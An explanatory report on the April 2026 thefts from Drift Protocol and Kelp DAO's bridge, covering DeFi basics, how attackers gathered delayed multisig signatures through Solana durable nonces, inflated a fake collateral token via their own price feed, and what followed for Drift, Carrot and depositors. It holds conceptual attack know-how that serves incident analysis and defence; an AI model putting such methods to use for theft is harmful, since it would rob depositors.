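# The April 2026 Drift and Kelp DAO Thefts and the Claim That North Korean Hackers Used AI

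## The two thefts in outline, and how decentralized finance works

In April 2026 attackers stole about $577 million in cryptocurrency in two thefts. On 1 April they took about $285 million from Drift Protocol, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. On 18 April they took about $292 million from the system that carries Kelp DAO's token between blockchains. Investigators blame North Korean hackers for both thefts. Some also suspect that the hackers used artificial intelligence to plan the attacks, but nobody has shown that they did.

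The dates and amounts come from TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026). TRM, a company that traces stolen cryptocurrency, blames two separate North Korean groups. By its count, the two thefts made up 3% of the year's crypto hacks through April and 76% of the money lost. TRM wrote there only that its analysts had "begun to speculate" about the use of AI. In May, TRM investigator Nick Carlsen went further, saying in Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink* that he strongly suspected North Koreans had used AI to engineer both thefts. Drift was hacked first and had to shut down. The Kelp theft followed and set off a run on Aave, the largest lender in decentralized finance, which had not been hacked. Some summaries confuse this order. Neither theft is still the year's largest, because a later hack of the exchange Binance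 is the biggest on record, according to 1news.az's *Crypto market value falls below $2 trillion for first time since 2024* (2026).

Drift, Kelp and Aave are part of decentralized finance, or DeFi, in which people trade, lend and borrow cryptocurrency through programs on a blockchain instead of through a bank or broker.

### Ledgers, contracts and keys

A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, which follow the same procedure to agree on a single ordered list of transactions. No single owner can delete an entry afterwards. A bank can block a suspicious transfer, but nobody can reverse a transaction on a blockchain, as Bloomberg points out. A theft victim has to hope that the thief returns the money or that it passes through somewhere a company or council can freeze it.

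DeFi runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that hold and move funds by fixed rules. A user sends tokens to a contract, which checks its conditions and either pays out or rejects the transaction. A DeFi service is called a protocol, a term that covers both the contracts and the people who run and govern them. These people matter more than the word "decentralized" suggests, because somebody has to be able to add a new token, raise a limit or repair a fault, and whoever holds the key to such changes may also be able to rewrite the rules and take the deposits.

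Protocols guard that key in two ways. A multisig is an account that acts only when a set number of its key holders have signed, say three out of five. A timelock forces a delay between approving an administrative change and putting it into effect. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026), a study of 72 attacks on the systems that link blockchains, notes that if one person's key can change the contract, a thief with that key can empty it in seconds, whereas requiring a majority of signers and then a 48-hour wait gives the defenders two days to notice. In four of the seven hacks whose timing the researchers could establish, the money left within an hour of the change of control. According to TRM Labs, Drift's multisig, its Security Council, had moved five days before the theft to a setup that required two signatures out of five and had no timelock.

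Ahmadvand and colleagues also distinguish between two kinds of hack. In the first, a bug lets the code do something it should have refused. In the second, the code runs as written, and the attacker exploits the keys, signers or data servers it relies on. The second kind accounts for 88% of reported bridge losses since 2023, and Kelp is their opening case. Drift was not a bridge, so their count excludes it, but it also belongs to the second kind because the attackers got real key holders to sign. A programmer checking both protocols' contracts line by line in March could therefore have approved them.

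### Lending and prices

A lending protocol such as Aave pools tokens from depositors, who earn interest, and lends them to borrowers, who pay it. The protocol runs no credit checks, so each loan is secured only by the collateral the borrower leaves with the protocol, in the form of other tokens worth more than the loan.

To compare the two sides, the contract needs prices, which it gets from a data feed called an oracle. The contract acts on whatever prices the oracle supplies, so an attacker who can create a convincing price for a worthless token can borrow real money against it. Drift's attackers invented a token and traded it back and forth to give it a price history.

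Suppose a borrower deposits $100 of collateral and the protocol allows a loan of 93% of its value, so the borrower takes out $93. If the collateral loses value, outsiders called liquidators may repay the debt and take the collateral, with a bonus, so the pool gets its money back. This works well when prices fall gradually, but not when they fall suddenly. If the collateral drops to $85 overnight, no liquidator will pay $93 for it, and the pool is $8 short. That $8 is bad debt, the part of a loan that its collateral no longer covers, and depositors bear the loss unless someone else pays.

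Another problem for depositors is that they can withdraw only the tokens that borrowers have not taken, so if many try to leave at once, the later ones have to wait. Even a modest amount of bad debt therefore gives every depositor a reason to withdraw before the others.

### Bridges: a hundred tokens and a hundred claims

Blockchains have no built-in way to read one another's ledgers, according to the *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) from LayerZero Labs, the company behind the messaging system Kelp built on. Yet people want to use the same token on several blockchains, often because transactions on Ethereum itself are expensive. Cheaper blockchains that settle on Ethereum, such as Arbitrum and Mantle, are called Layer 2s, or L2s. A bridge lets people use a token on another blockchain by locking the original and issuing a matching claim there.

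Suppose holders deposit 100 tokens in a bridge contract on Ethereum, and the bridge issues 100 claims on an L2. Each claim is worth one token because its holder can exchange it for one. To make the exchange, the contract on the L2 destroys the claim, a message reporting this goes to Ethereum, and the contract there releases one token. If holders return ten claims, the bridge releases ten tokens, leaving 90 tokens to back the remaining 90 claims. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) gives the rule that the tokens locked on Ethereum for Kelp's bridge must always at least equal the total claims on all other chains.

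In the example of 100 tokens and 100 claims, if a thief gets the Ethereum contract to accept a false message that all 100 claims are gone, the contract releases the 100 tokens to the thief. These tokens are genuine, so the thief can sell them or borrow against them. The 100 claims are still in their owners' wallets on the L2 and may trade at the old price until the news spreads, but no tokens back them.

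If someone later recovers 26 of the tokens, the holders can either race for them, so that 26 claims are paid in full and 74 get nothing, or share them at about a quarter of a token each. Kelp's bridge ended up in a similar position. By Aave's figures, it held 116,723 tokens just before the theft and 223 just after. Two days later it held 40,373 tokens against 152,577 claims, enough to cover 26% of them. Both numbers seem too high for a bridge that the attacker had just emptied, probably because the attacker sent some of the stolen tokens back across the bridge to Arbitrum, which locked those tokens again and created new claims.

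The security of this design depends on who verifies the message. In LayerZero's system, a service called a verifier, or DVN (Decentralized Verifier Network), confirms to an application that a message from another blockchain is real. The application's owner chooses how many verifiers must agree. Kelp required only one, and the attackers tricked it into confirming a fake message.

A token that exists on many chains but has a single store of backing is also vulnerable because any route that can release the backing can empty it for everyone, a point Ahmadvand and colleagues stress. The false message in the Kelp theft purported to come from a blockchain called Unichain. People who held Kelp's token on Base or Mantle lost most of their backing, even though they may never have used Unichain.

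### Restaked ether and rsETH

The token, rsETH, is based on restaking, an extension of the staking that Ethereum relies on for its security. In staking, owners of ether put it up as a deposit behind the computers that validate transactions. They earn a yield, but can lose some of the deposit if those computers fail in their duties. Restaking uses the same deposit to secure other services as well, so the owner earns more but has more ways to lose some of the deposit. EigenLayer, the main restaking platform, held about $19 billion in October 2025, according to *Financial Dynamics and Interconnected Risk of Liquid Restaking* (Sevim and Ferreira Torres, 2026).

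Restaked ether takes time to withdraw, a problem Kelp's product addresses. According to Kelp DAO's introductory paper for users, *rsETH*, a customer deposits staked ether and receives rsETH, a token representing a share of everything in Kelp's pool. Kelp spreads the deposits among operators who do the validating, and as rewards come in, each rsETH becomes a claim on slightly more ether. The holder can redeem it through Kelp, sell it on the market immediately, or use it elsewhere in DeFi. By October 2025 there was $1.97 billion of rsETH on 16 blockchains. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Kelp DAO bridge hacked for $292 million* (2026) puts the tokens stolen in April at 18% of the supply in circulation.

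Many holders used rsETH to borrow on Aave. Someone who needs ether can pledge rsETH as collateral, keep earning its yield, and borrow WETH, which is ether wrapped as a standard token. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *KelpDAO chain reaction* (2026), $100 of rsETH was enough to borrow $93 in WETH.

That ratio also invites a loop. The borrower turns the $93 into more rsETH, pledges it, borrows another $86, and goes round again. Carried on without end, the loop turns $100 into

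$$\frac{100}{1-0.93} \approx 1{,}429$$

dollars of rsETH, against about $1,329 of debt. As long as rsETH yields more than the WETH loan costs, the owner collects that difference on fourteen times the original stake. A fall of 7% in rsETH against ether wipes the stake out. Such a thin margin was defensible for ordinary price swings, because a claim on ether rises and falls with ether and so does the debt. It offered very little protection if the ether behind the claim went missing.

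Sevim and Ferreira Torres had studied a related risk using data on Renzo, one of Kelp's competitors. Spreading Renzo's token to more blockchains was associated with higher revenue, which gave Renzo a reason to keep building bridges, even though each one added a risk. They concluded that too few of Renzo's tokens were bridged to threaten staking and restaking as a whole. That may well be right, but in the Kelp case lenders suffered the worst of the damage.

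### The size of the sector, and why losses travel

Bloomberg put DeFi at $130 billion in mid-May 2026, but that figure is uncertain. The usual measure is total value locked, the market value of everything users have deposited in the protocols' contracts. TokenPost's *DeFi TVL Slips to $80 Billion as Bitcoin, Solana Lead Weekly Declines* (2026), using data from the tracking site DefiLlama, put it at $80 billion on 29 May, down from about $113 billion at the start of the year. EconoTimes' *DeFi TVL Hits Lowest Since Aug. 21* (2026) put it at $84 billion at the end of October.

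Bloomberg did not explain its figure, but double counting is a plausible reason for the gap. If someone stakes one ether, deposits the receipt with Kelp and pledges the resulting rsETH on Aave, the same ether can count toward the totals of three protocols. Saggese, Fröwis and colleagues (2026), in *How is Total Value Locked Computed in Decentralized Finance?*, found that published estimates for Ethereum alone ran from $60 billion to $170 billion in mid-2026, depending on the method. The data support only a rough figure of around $100 billion.

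The double counting that complicates the statistics also reflects how DeFi is built in layers. Wu (2026), in *Tokens All the Way Down*, traced about 10,200 tokens to their underlying assets and found that by late 2025 each dollar of base assets, such as ether or dollar-backed coins, supported $4.70 of claims. Banks do something similar when they lend out deposits and borrowers deposit the money again. In DeFi, each new layer is usually another protocol's token, and a token three layers up carries the risks of every protocol below it. DeFi also has less oversight. Bank regulators routinely test large lenders' cyber defences, while DeFi projects vary widely in how much they can spend on security.

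An attack that drains a bridge between blockchains can lower the price of the bridged token and leave lenders on another network with bad debt. *Interoperability Effects* (2026), a study of lending across several blockchains, describes this process in general terms.

Before the Kelp theft, someone could deposit plain WETH with Aave on Mantle, never own any rsETH, and still be exposed to it, because the pool lent some of that WETH to people who pledged rsETH as collateral. The value of rsETH on Mantle depended on the tokens locked in Kelp's bridge on Ethereum. The bridge relied on a single verifier, which relied on a handful of servers. The depositor's savings therefore depended on the security of machines at LayerZero Labs, a company with which the depositor had no dealings. Aave had accepted rsETH in 11 of its 23 markets, and its own contracts worked as designed throughout. Drift's losses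 spread in the same way on a smaller scale. Carrot, a project with money on the exchange, announced on 30 April that it was closing.

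## The theft from Drift Protocol on 1 April

Drift Protocol was the largest exchange on Solana for perpetual futures, which are bets on a price that a trader can hold open indefinitely, often with borrowed money. It also took deposits and made loans. The attackers got two members of its Security Council to sign away control of the exchange, used that control to list a worthless token as collateral, and borrowed other people's deposits against it. They spent about six months preparing the theft and emptied the vaults in minutes.

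Drift published its account in parts rather than in one technical post-mortem: a timeline within a day of the theft, a longer account of the infiltration on 4 April, and later updates on its recovery plans. Most of the technical detail comes from security firms that examined the transactions on Solana's public ledger. The ledger records which transactions ran and when, but not what the signers thought they were approving, so published accounts of what they thought are mostly inference.

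### The trading firm

Around autumn 2025, a group approached Drift contributors at a large crypto conference. They introduced themselves as a quantitative trading firm, which trades using mathematical models, and said they wanted to connect their strategies to Drift. According to Drift, they opened a Telegram chat at the first meeting and kept seeking out particular contributors at conferences in several countries over the next six months. They understood the technology, knew how the exchange worked and had professional histories that a contributor could look up.

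Between December and January they set up a vault on Drift, the usual way for a trading firm to run a strategy there. They filled in the form describing their strategy, attended several working sessions with staff, asked informed questions and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. The deposit was about a third of one percent of what they later took.

Collins (2026) argues in *Why the Drift Protocol Hack Changes Everything About Web3 Security* that the in-person meetings matter more than the amount stolen. State-backed thieves had previously worked remotely, through fake job offers and messages from strangers, so crypto teams could treat meeting someone in person as a check on their identity. That check failed at Drift because the attackers sent intermediaries who could pass it.

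The group also shared links to projects and tools it claimed to be building, as real trading firms did. Drift suspects two of them. One contributor's computer may have been infected after the contributor copied a code repository that the group presented as the website for its vault. Drift pointed to a known flaw in two popular code editors that allowed hidden code to run as soon as a user opened a folder. Another contributor downloaded a test version of an app that the group described as its own wallet.

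Drift called these findings preliminary. The evidence that the trading firm was a front is fairly strong, because the group wiped its Telegram chats and the malicious software as the theft happened, a detail The Record also highlighted. The evidence for how the attackers got from an infected device to a signature is much weaker. Drift did not say whether either contributor sat on the Security Council. In *Inside the Drift Exploit*, Choudhury (2026) wrote only that the two infections "likely" gave the attackers the access or intelligence they needed. In June, Drift (2026) announced that the security company Mandiant had finished its forensic review and blamed a North Korean group, but the announcement added nothing about how the attackers had obtained the signatures.

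### Signatures that do not expire

The attackers needed two council members to approve a transaction that would hand over the exchange's administrative powers. A signed transaction on Solana normally expires quickly, which makes it hard to collect such approvals by trickery.

Every ordinary Solana transaction includes the fingerprint of a recent block, called a blockhash. The computers that run the network accept the transaction only if that fingerprint is among the last 151. A new block can appear every 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, so the signature lasts for somewhere between

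$$151 \times 0.4 \approx 60 \quad\text{and}\quad 151 \times 0.6 \approx 91$$

seconds. The rule exists for the sake of speed. As Eiderman, in *Drift Protocol Hack using Solana Durable Nonces*, explains, the network has to reject duplicate transactions, and with a short expiry it needs to remember only the last minute or two of them. The rule also happens to protect signers, since anyone who tricks them into signing something has to use it almost immediately.

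A durable nonce removes the deadline. Someone creates a small account on the blockchain that stores a one-time value, the nonce, and the transaction includes that value in place of the blockhash. The signed transaction then stays valid until somebody submits it, when the network replaces the stored value so that nobody can run the same transaction twice. A company can use this feature to sign transactions on a machine that never connects to the internet, or to prepare an emergency withdrawal months before it might need one.

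Durable nonces let a thief collect signatures and use them later. Eiderman, whose company Utila makes wallet software, says that if one deceived member's approval had appeared on the blockchain by itself, the other four members or their monitoring tools could have inspected it and raised the alarm. The attackers therefore wanted to release both approvals together. Under the ordinary rules, they would have had to deceive two people within about a minute of each other, but durable nonces allowed them to do so on different days and keep the signatures.

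BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) adds that a signer cannot take back such a signature unless whoever controls the nonce account changes the stored value by hand. Anyone can create a nonce account and assign it to another person, and Eiderman found that the attackers had assigned such accounts to the council members. The members may therefore have been able to cancel their signatures through accounts they did not know existed.

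Drift called the theft "a novel attack involving durable nonces", in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). It may have been the first theft of this size to use them, but the danger was already public knowledge. Thirteen months earlier, OtterSec's *Solana Multisig Security* (2025) had warned that an attacker could collect signatures through durable nonces and use them later. It first advised multisig teams to check that no signer had a nonce account, which anyone can look up. Solana's developers have since proposed removing the feature in 2027, according to Brooks's *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (2026).

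Four nonce accounts appeared on 23 March, two linked to members of Drift's council and two to the attackers, according to the company's timeline as summarised in Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack*. BlockSec takes this to mean that two of the five council members had already signed something. That is likely but not certain, because the attackers could create an account in a member's name before getting that member to sign. The ledger proves only the two signatures used on 1 April.

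### What the signers saw

The two approvals were genuine. Drift reported no sign that anyone had stolen the signers' seed phrases, the master passwords from which a wallet derives its keys, and said that every member used a cold wallet, a device that keeps the key offline. So two people, or at least their devices, approved a transfer of control over the exchange. Collins quotes Drift's explanation that the approvals were "likely" obtained through targeted social engineering or "transaction misrepresentation".

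A cold wallet protects the key but is much less useful for checking what the key is signing. For a complicated Solana transaction, Collins writes, the device shows raw hexadecimal, strings of digits and letters that can run to thousands of characters. Nobody reads these strings in practice, and Eiderman adds that most wallets give no special warning when a transaction uses a durable nonce. Charles Guillemet, technology chief of the wallet maker Ledger, said in Stocktwits' *$280M Drift Protocol Hack Mirrors $1.5B Bybit Breach* that the signers may have thought they were approving a legitimate operation.

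Both Collins and Eiderman compare the theft with the 2025 theft of about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit. In that case, the attackers tampered with the web page where staff reviewed transactions, so that a change of ownership looked like a regular transfer. A similar attack on Drift would explain the known facts. An infected laptop would show the signer a routine request, the cold wallet would show the real one in a form nobody can read, and the signer would approve it.

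This is the best available explanation, but Drift has not published the requests that the signers received. Somebody the signers trusted may simply have asked them to approve a routine-looking transaction, without any malware affecting the request. Clean, separate signing computers would help against malware but do little against a misleading request from a trusted person.

### The council changes on 27 March

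Four days after the nonce accounts appeared, Drift replaced its Security Council. The company described this as a planned migration that followed a change of membership. According to Blockaid's *$285M Gone*, only one of the five signers carried over from the old council.

BlockSec found that the migration voided the signatures collected up to that point. The attackers therefore could not use signatures from before 27 March in the theft on 1 April and had to collect new ones. A Solana signature covers the exact contents of a transaction, including the accounts it acts on, and the earlier signatures presumably named a council that no longer controlled the exchange.

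By 30 March, a new nonce account had appeared for a member of the new council, and Drift concluded that the attackers now had what it called "effective access to 2/5 signers". It is not obvious how one new account for one member would give them two signatures. The member who carried over from the old council may have been one of those the attackers had already deceived. That member's nonce account from 23 March would still have worked for a new signature, because a nonce account belongs to a person rather than a council. Eiderman instead describes new accounts created for both victims a day before the theft. Drift's timeline fits the first explanation better but does not confirm it.

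In either case, the attackers worked strikingly fast. Four of the five signers were new, and within three days the attackers had a valid approval from at least one of them. BlockSec suggests that the migration may have helped, because new council members expect administrative requests and are more willing to sign them. This is a reasonable guess, but there is no direct evidence for it.

How much the migration weakened Drift is less certain than most accounts imply. TRM Labs wrote in *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* that the move to two signatures and no timelock "created the exploitable gap". But the attackers had set up nonce accounts for two council members four days before the migration, so they apparently expected to get past the old council too.

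Accounts differ on the old council's rules. Rekt's *Drift Protocol*, an anonymous article, reports that the migration lowered the threshold from three signatures to two. BlockSec treats two signatures as already enough on 23 March. Choudhury writes that the migration removed an earlier delay, "typically 24 to 72 hours", which sounds more like a description of common practice than of Drift's own setting. If the old council needed three signatures and then a wait, the attackers were still short of their goal when Drift changed the rules in their favour. If it needed only two and no wait, the migration undid a week of their work and did not help them, though it may have distracted some signers. None of these accounts offers evidence that the attackers arranged the change.

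The sources agree that on 1 April Drift's council could act with two of five signatures and no delay, which was loose by the standards of other Solana protocols. In a comparison that Rekt reproduces, the lender Kamino required five of ten signatures and a 12-hour wait, and Jupiter Lend required four of seven and the same wait. Blockaid assumes that Drift wanted to be able to act quickly, as an emergency council needs to, but two signatures were also enough to change the exchange's administrator.

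### CarbonVote

While they worked on the signers, the attackers prepared a token to use as collateral. On 11 March they withdrew 10 ether, worth roughly $21,000, from Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools many people's deposits so that outsiders cannot easily tell whose money comes out. The attackers used the money to create a token called CarbonVote (CVT) on Solana.

They issued 750 million units and kept about 80% of them. Rekt puts the cost of issuing them at $1.19. They then opened a small market for the token on Raydium, an automated exchange where anyone can open a market by depositing a pair of tokens. TRM Labs says they put in a few thousand dollars, while Blockaid, Rekt and *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* (c4lvin, 2026) all say about $500. Over the next weeks they wash traded the token, buying and selling it among their own wallets at close to $1.

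At $1 each, 750 million tokens are worth $750 million on paper. A little arithmetic shows how empty that number is. In the most common kind of automated market, a pool holds two assets and sets the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Suppose the pool held $250 in cash and 250 CarbonVote, for a price of $1. Someone who sold $n$ tokens into it would receive, before fees,

$$\frac{250\,n}{250+n}$$

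dollars. One token would fetch almost exactly $1. But 250 tokens would fetch only $125, and 500 million would fetch just under $250, because the pool has no more cash to give. The price of $1 was accurate for a sale of a few tokens and meaningless for the quantity the attackers intended to pledge.

BlockSec, Blockaid, c4lvin and Rekt say that the attackers controlled the price feed for CarbonVote. TRM Labs and Choudhury write that Drift's oracles picked up the artificial price and treated CarbonVote as a real asset, which suggests that the wash trading fooled an independent feed. A well-designed oracle would account for a token's liquidity before reporting its price.

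The second account is more convincing, because c4lvin explains how it worked. Drift's administrator can add a market and choose its price feed. Many of Drift's markets relied on established feeds, but Pyth, a major provider, had none for CarbonVote. Drift had no market in the token before 1 April, so it had no need for its existing oracles to track it. The attackers set up their own feed on Switchboard, a network where custom feeds are fairly easy to create. Once they had the administrator's powers, they told Drift to use that feed, and the exchange accepted its price.

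The three weeks of fake trades may still have been useful to the attackers. According to Blockaid, the trades supplied the price that the attackers' feed reported. They also made the token look ordinary to anyone who came across it, since public price trackers showed it at about $1. The attackers may also have been preparing for the possibility that they would get less than full control. They created CarbonVote eleven days before the first nonce accounts appeared, when they could not have been sure how much control they would get.

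### From takeover to last withdrawal

The theft on 1 April used both lines of preparation. The wallet that would receive the stolen money was active from 24 March, and c4lvin found small test transactions in it from about a week before the theft. The address that would take over as administrator made its first transaction on 31 March.

On 1 April, Drift made a routine test withdrawal from its insurance fund. About a minute later, shortly after 16:05 UTC, the attackers submitted the two transactions they had been holding. BlockSec thinks they were watching the exchange and waiting for a sign that it was working normally. The timing is consistent with this, but one coincidence is weak evidence of why they acted when they did.

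The first transaction created a proposal to make the attackers' address the administrator and recorded one council member's approval. The second added another member's approval and executed the proposal. The transactions ran four slots (Solana's time intervals for blocks) apart, or about two seconds. With no timelock, the change took effect immediately.

The attackers then removed the exchange's main defences in a single transaction. They listed CarbonVote as a new market and named their own price feed for it. They set the token's collateral weight, the share of a deposit's value that a customer can borrow against, to the maximum. They also raised the withdrawal limits on five of the exchange's important assets.

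Those limits existed to stop unusually large outflows. According to Blockaid, the figure for USDC, a coin worth one dollar, went from 25 trillion to 500 trillion. Software usually counts tokens in their smallest units, and one USDC contains a million of them. If Blockaid's figures do too, the limit rose from $25 million to $500 million, far more than the exchange held in USDC. Blockaid's figure for JLP, a token that represents a share in a pool of assets on the exchange Jupiter, rose a hundred-thousandfold.

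According to c4lvin, the worst flaw in Drift's design was that one transaction could do all of this. The program did not cap a new market's collateral weight or require a separate waiting period to change it. The security firm Neodyme reviewed the administrator's powers in 2024 and did not list them as a problem, according to Rekt, which relied on a researcher who read the audit report after the theft. An auditor can defend that decision because every exchange needs someone who can add markets.

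Next the attackers opened a customer account and deposited CarbonVote. Blockaid and Rekt put the deposit at 500 million tokens and c4lvin at 785 million. The larger figure is hard to square with a supply of 750 million, of which the attackers held about 600 million. With 500 million tokens, a price of about $1 and a weight close to 100%, the account could borrow

$$500{,}000{,}000 \times \$1 \times 1 = \$500 \text{ million},$$

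which was more than enough. To Drift's contracts, the attackers were now a very rich customer with a well-secured loan. Nothing in the rules they had just rewritten gave the contracts a reason to refuse.

The withdrawals began about thirty seconds after the takeover. Blockaid puts the start of the attack at 16:05:39, and Choudhury puts the first large withdrawal, of more than 41 million JLP, at 16:06:09, which matches Rekt's second-by-second account. TRM Labs and BlockSec count 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes, while Rekt reports that the vaults were empty after 128 seconds. These sources may be counting different sets of transactions.

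The difference would have mattered little to anyone trying to stop the theft. The first public warning came about an hour after the takeover, when the head of Helius, a firm that runs infrastructure for Solana, wrote that Drift might be under attack. At around 18:00 UTC, nearly two hours after the last withdrawal on either count, Drift told customers to stop depositing and said this was not an April Fools' joke. It then suspended deposits and withdrawals.

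In its later inventory, Drift put the loss at $295.7 million across 19 assets, about $10 million more than the $285 million in most reports. The difference seems to come from 125,000 SOL, Solana's own currency, worth $10.4 million. Drift's inventory includes this SOL and Rekt's list does not, but the two otherwise match almost line by line. JLP accounted for $159.3 million, more than half of the loss, and USDC for $71.4 million. The rest included wrapped bitcoin and ether, several kinds of staked SOL, and $4.1 million in Fartcoin. Blockaid found 133 JLP left in a vault that had held 41.7 million.

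## What became of Drift and the projects that depended on it

Bloomberg was referring to Drift when it wrote in May that the April hacks had caused a platform "to fail". That was a fair description of Drift's finances, but the exchange suspended trading only temporarily. It raised money from Tether, the company behind the stablecoin USDT, and reopened in September under the name Velocity. When Drift's customers could claim compensation in October, it came to about one cent for each dollar they had lost. Carrot, a much smaller savings service that had not itself been hacked, closed permanently.

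Before the theft, Drift held more than $550 million, according to SolanaFloor's *Drift Protocol $285M Exploit*. *Op risk data*, a roundup of financial firms' losses, says the thieves took about half of Drift's assets. But Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026), published on 5 May, lists only about $3.8 million in remaining assets, plus an insurance fund of about $20 million. Drift does not explain what happened to the rest. Other customers probably withdrew some of it, because the exchange did not pause until 18:31 UTC, almost two and a half hours after the takeover, and the plan mentions withdrawals by people unconnected to the attackers.

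Drift was insolvent: it owed its customers $295 million and had $3.8 million left. It said it had "temporarily suspended" its core functions, while Woodard (2026), in *DRIFT's "Recovery Token" is a Distressed Amortization Debt Vehicle*, wrote that it had "completely shut down". Both descriptions are accurate, since customers could not trade but the team stayed on to rebuild.

The exchange's token, DRIFT, fell about 40% on the day of the theft, according to *DRIFT Token Crashes 40% After Protocol Exploited for About $280mn* (2026). By early May it traded just under $0.04. DRIFT gives holders a vote on how the protocol is run but no claim on its revenue, as Blockworks' *Velocity Token Transparency Filing* notes. The recovery plan offered DRIFT holders nothing. At the end of September the Drift Foundation, which handles the repayments, was still deciding what to do with the token.

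### How Carrot failed without being hacked

Carrot took deposits of stablecoins, tokens meant to stay worth one dollar, and moved them between DeFi services seeking the best interest rate. Depositors received a token called CRT, a claim on the pooled money. Two other products, Boost and Turbo, offered higher returns. BlockEden.xyz's *Carrot Protocol's Shutdown Just Proved DeFi's Composability Was a Contagion Vector* (2026) explains that both relied partly on Drift, so Carrot's positions also lost money when the attackers emptied Drift's vaults.

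Suppose a service holds $100 for its depositors and keeps $40 of it at an exchange. If the exchange loses the $40, the service can repay only 60 cents on the dollar, even though its own contracts still work. Borrowing makes the loss worse. A customer who puts in $100 and borrows another $100 has a $200 position, with $80 of it at the exchange. After the theft, the position is worth $120 and the customer still owes $100, so only $20 of the original $100 stake is left, an 80% loss.

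Such a loss gives the remaining depositors a reason to leave, as bad debt does at a lender, and the service earns less as deposits shrink. More than 90% of Carrot's capital left in the weeks after the theft, according to Index.vn's *Carrot to Shut Down After Drift Protocol Losses*. On 30 April Carrot announced that it was closing and called the effect of the hack "catastrophic for our continued operations", in a post that EtherWorld's *Carrot Shuts Down After Drift Exploit Fallout* (2026) reproduces. It gave customers until 14 May to withdraw, after which it would unwind their borrowing itself to free money for CRT holders. Carrot promised to distribute anything Drift might repay according to customers' recorded balances.

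The sums were small compared with Drift's. Carrot's deposits peaked at $34 million in September 2025, according to DefiLlama. Index.vn's *Solana Yield Protocol Carrot Shuts Down After Drift Exploit Drains $8M* (2026) puts the damage at $8 million, but this figure may combine the money lost at Drift with the withdrawals that followed. By late October, about $1,530 in deposits remained.

BlockEden.xyz stresses that Carrot had no wrongdoer of its own and "did exactly what its docs said it would do". The code did work as documented, but somebody also decided how much of the customers' money to place with a single exchange, and that decision was enough to ruin Carrot without a bug in its code.

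### Other projects with money in Drift

SolanaFloor counted 19 applications that had confirmed some effect from the theft. Chaos Labs' *Drift's Contagion Loop* gives early estimates for several of them:

| Project | Estimated exposure | What was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral Trade | $3.67 million | Some vaults and strategies |
| Elemental | $2.9 million | Mostly fixed deposits in SOL |
| Reflect | At least $1.95 million | Dollar tokens, with redemptions frozen |
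| Ranger | $919,000 | A dollar token; about 6% of the project's deposits |
| Exponent | $525,000 | Markets for Reflect's tokens |
| Piggybank | $106,400 | About 2.6% of its funds |

These figures total about $10 million, possibly with some double counting, since Exponent's markets dealt in Reflect's tokens. The $295 million already includes these losses, because the projects were Drift's customers. The losses passed to people who may not have known their money was in Drift. The percentages matter more than the dollar amounts, because a project can plausibly make up a 3% or 6% loss from later income, but a much larger one leads depositors to withdraw their money.

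Project 0 (P0) let people borrow against assets they held elsewhere, including deposits at Drift, so the theft threatened the collateral behind those loans. Delphi Digital's *$250M Stolen From Drift* (2026) reports that P0 paused while it worked out how much bad debt it had and how to divide that debt among its users. Aave later had the same problem on a far larger scale after the Kelp theft.

### What Tether offered

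Drift needed money to reopen and found it within about two weeks. On 16 April Tether (2026) announced up to $127.5 million in support, and other partners offered up to $20 million more. The total of almost $150 million, which reports often described as a rescue, is a maximum, and part of the money was never meant for the victims.

The largest part of the $127.5 million plan was a $100 million credit facility linked to the exchange's revenue, according to FinanceFeeds' *Tether Backs Drift Protocol With $127.5M Plan Following $280M Exploit*. The rest was grants and loans to market makers, firms that constantly offer to buy and sell so that other traders can find a price. Drift said the market-making facility was $20 million. If that is part of the total, about $7.5 million is left for grants.

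Tether would pay in stages, based on what the exchange had earned in the previous quarter. Woodard, an analyst at the investment firm Arca, interprets this as Tether matching the revenue that goes to victims, so it would pay very little if the exchange did little business. Woodard also asked where Tether ranked in the order of repayment. Lenders that rescue a bankrupt company are usually repaid before its older creditors, but Drift had not said whether Tether would be repaid before customers or had bought a stake in the business instead.

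Tether benefited immediately because Drift agreed to settle trades in Tether's stablecoin, USDT, instead of USDC, which is issued by its rival Circle. Tether said the change would move more than 128,000 users to USDT. USDC had about $8.1 billion in circulation on Solana, against $3 billion for USDT, according to Kubinec (2026), in *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift*. Many Drift customers were also angry with Circle for not freezing the stolen USDC, and a law firm had filed a class action against it two days before Tether's announcement, according to COIN360. Kubinec called Tether a "lender of last resort", a phrase normally used for central banks, although central banks do not usually ask borrowers to change currency.

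### A token for every dollar lost

Drift offered each affected wallet one recovery token, later named DFX, for every dollar of verified loss, rather than returning deposits. It valued the losses at prices from 16:06:00 UTC on 1 April, nine seconds before the first large withdrawal. Someone who lost SOL therefore has a claim in dollars and will not benefit if SOL's price rises. Drift could not simply return its few remaining assets, because all its lending markets drew on the same pool, and paying some depositors first would have left others short.

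Woodard compares the tokens to claims in a bankruptcy. They represent a share of a recovery pool, which Drift started with its leftover assets and intends to fill from the exchange's revenue, Tether's and the partners' contributions, and any stolen money that investigators recover. Holders can redeem DFX for their share, sell it to someone else or wait. Claims opened on 1 October, when the pool held $3.11 million against a supply of about 299.5 million tokens, so each DFX was worth

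$$\frac{3.11}{299.5} \approx \$0.0104.$$

The May plan had said that redemptions would start only once the pool passed $5 million, but Drift opened them anyway.

Redeeming a token destroys it and ends the customer's claim. Each person who redeems takes only a proportional share of the pool, so the remaining tokens keep the same value until new money arrives. If half the holders had redeemed on the first day, the others would still have had about one cent per token. A later payment of $100 million would then bring the value to about 68 cents, compared with about 34 cents if everyone had waited. Drift will destroy any tokens left unclaimed by 1 January 2028 without paying anything out, which raises the value of the rest, as CoinGape's *DFX Goes Live* points out.

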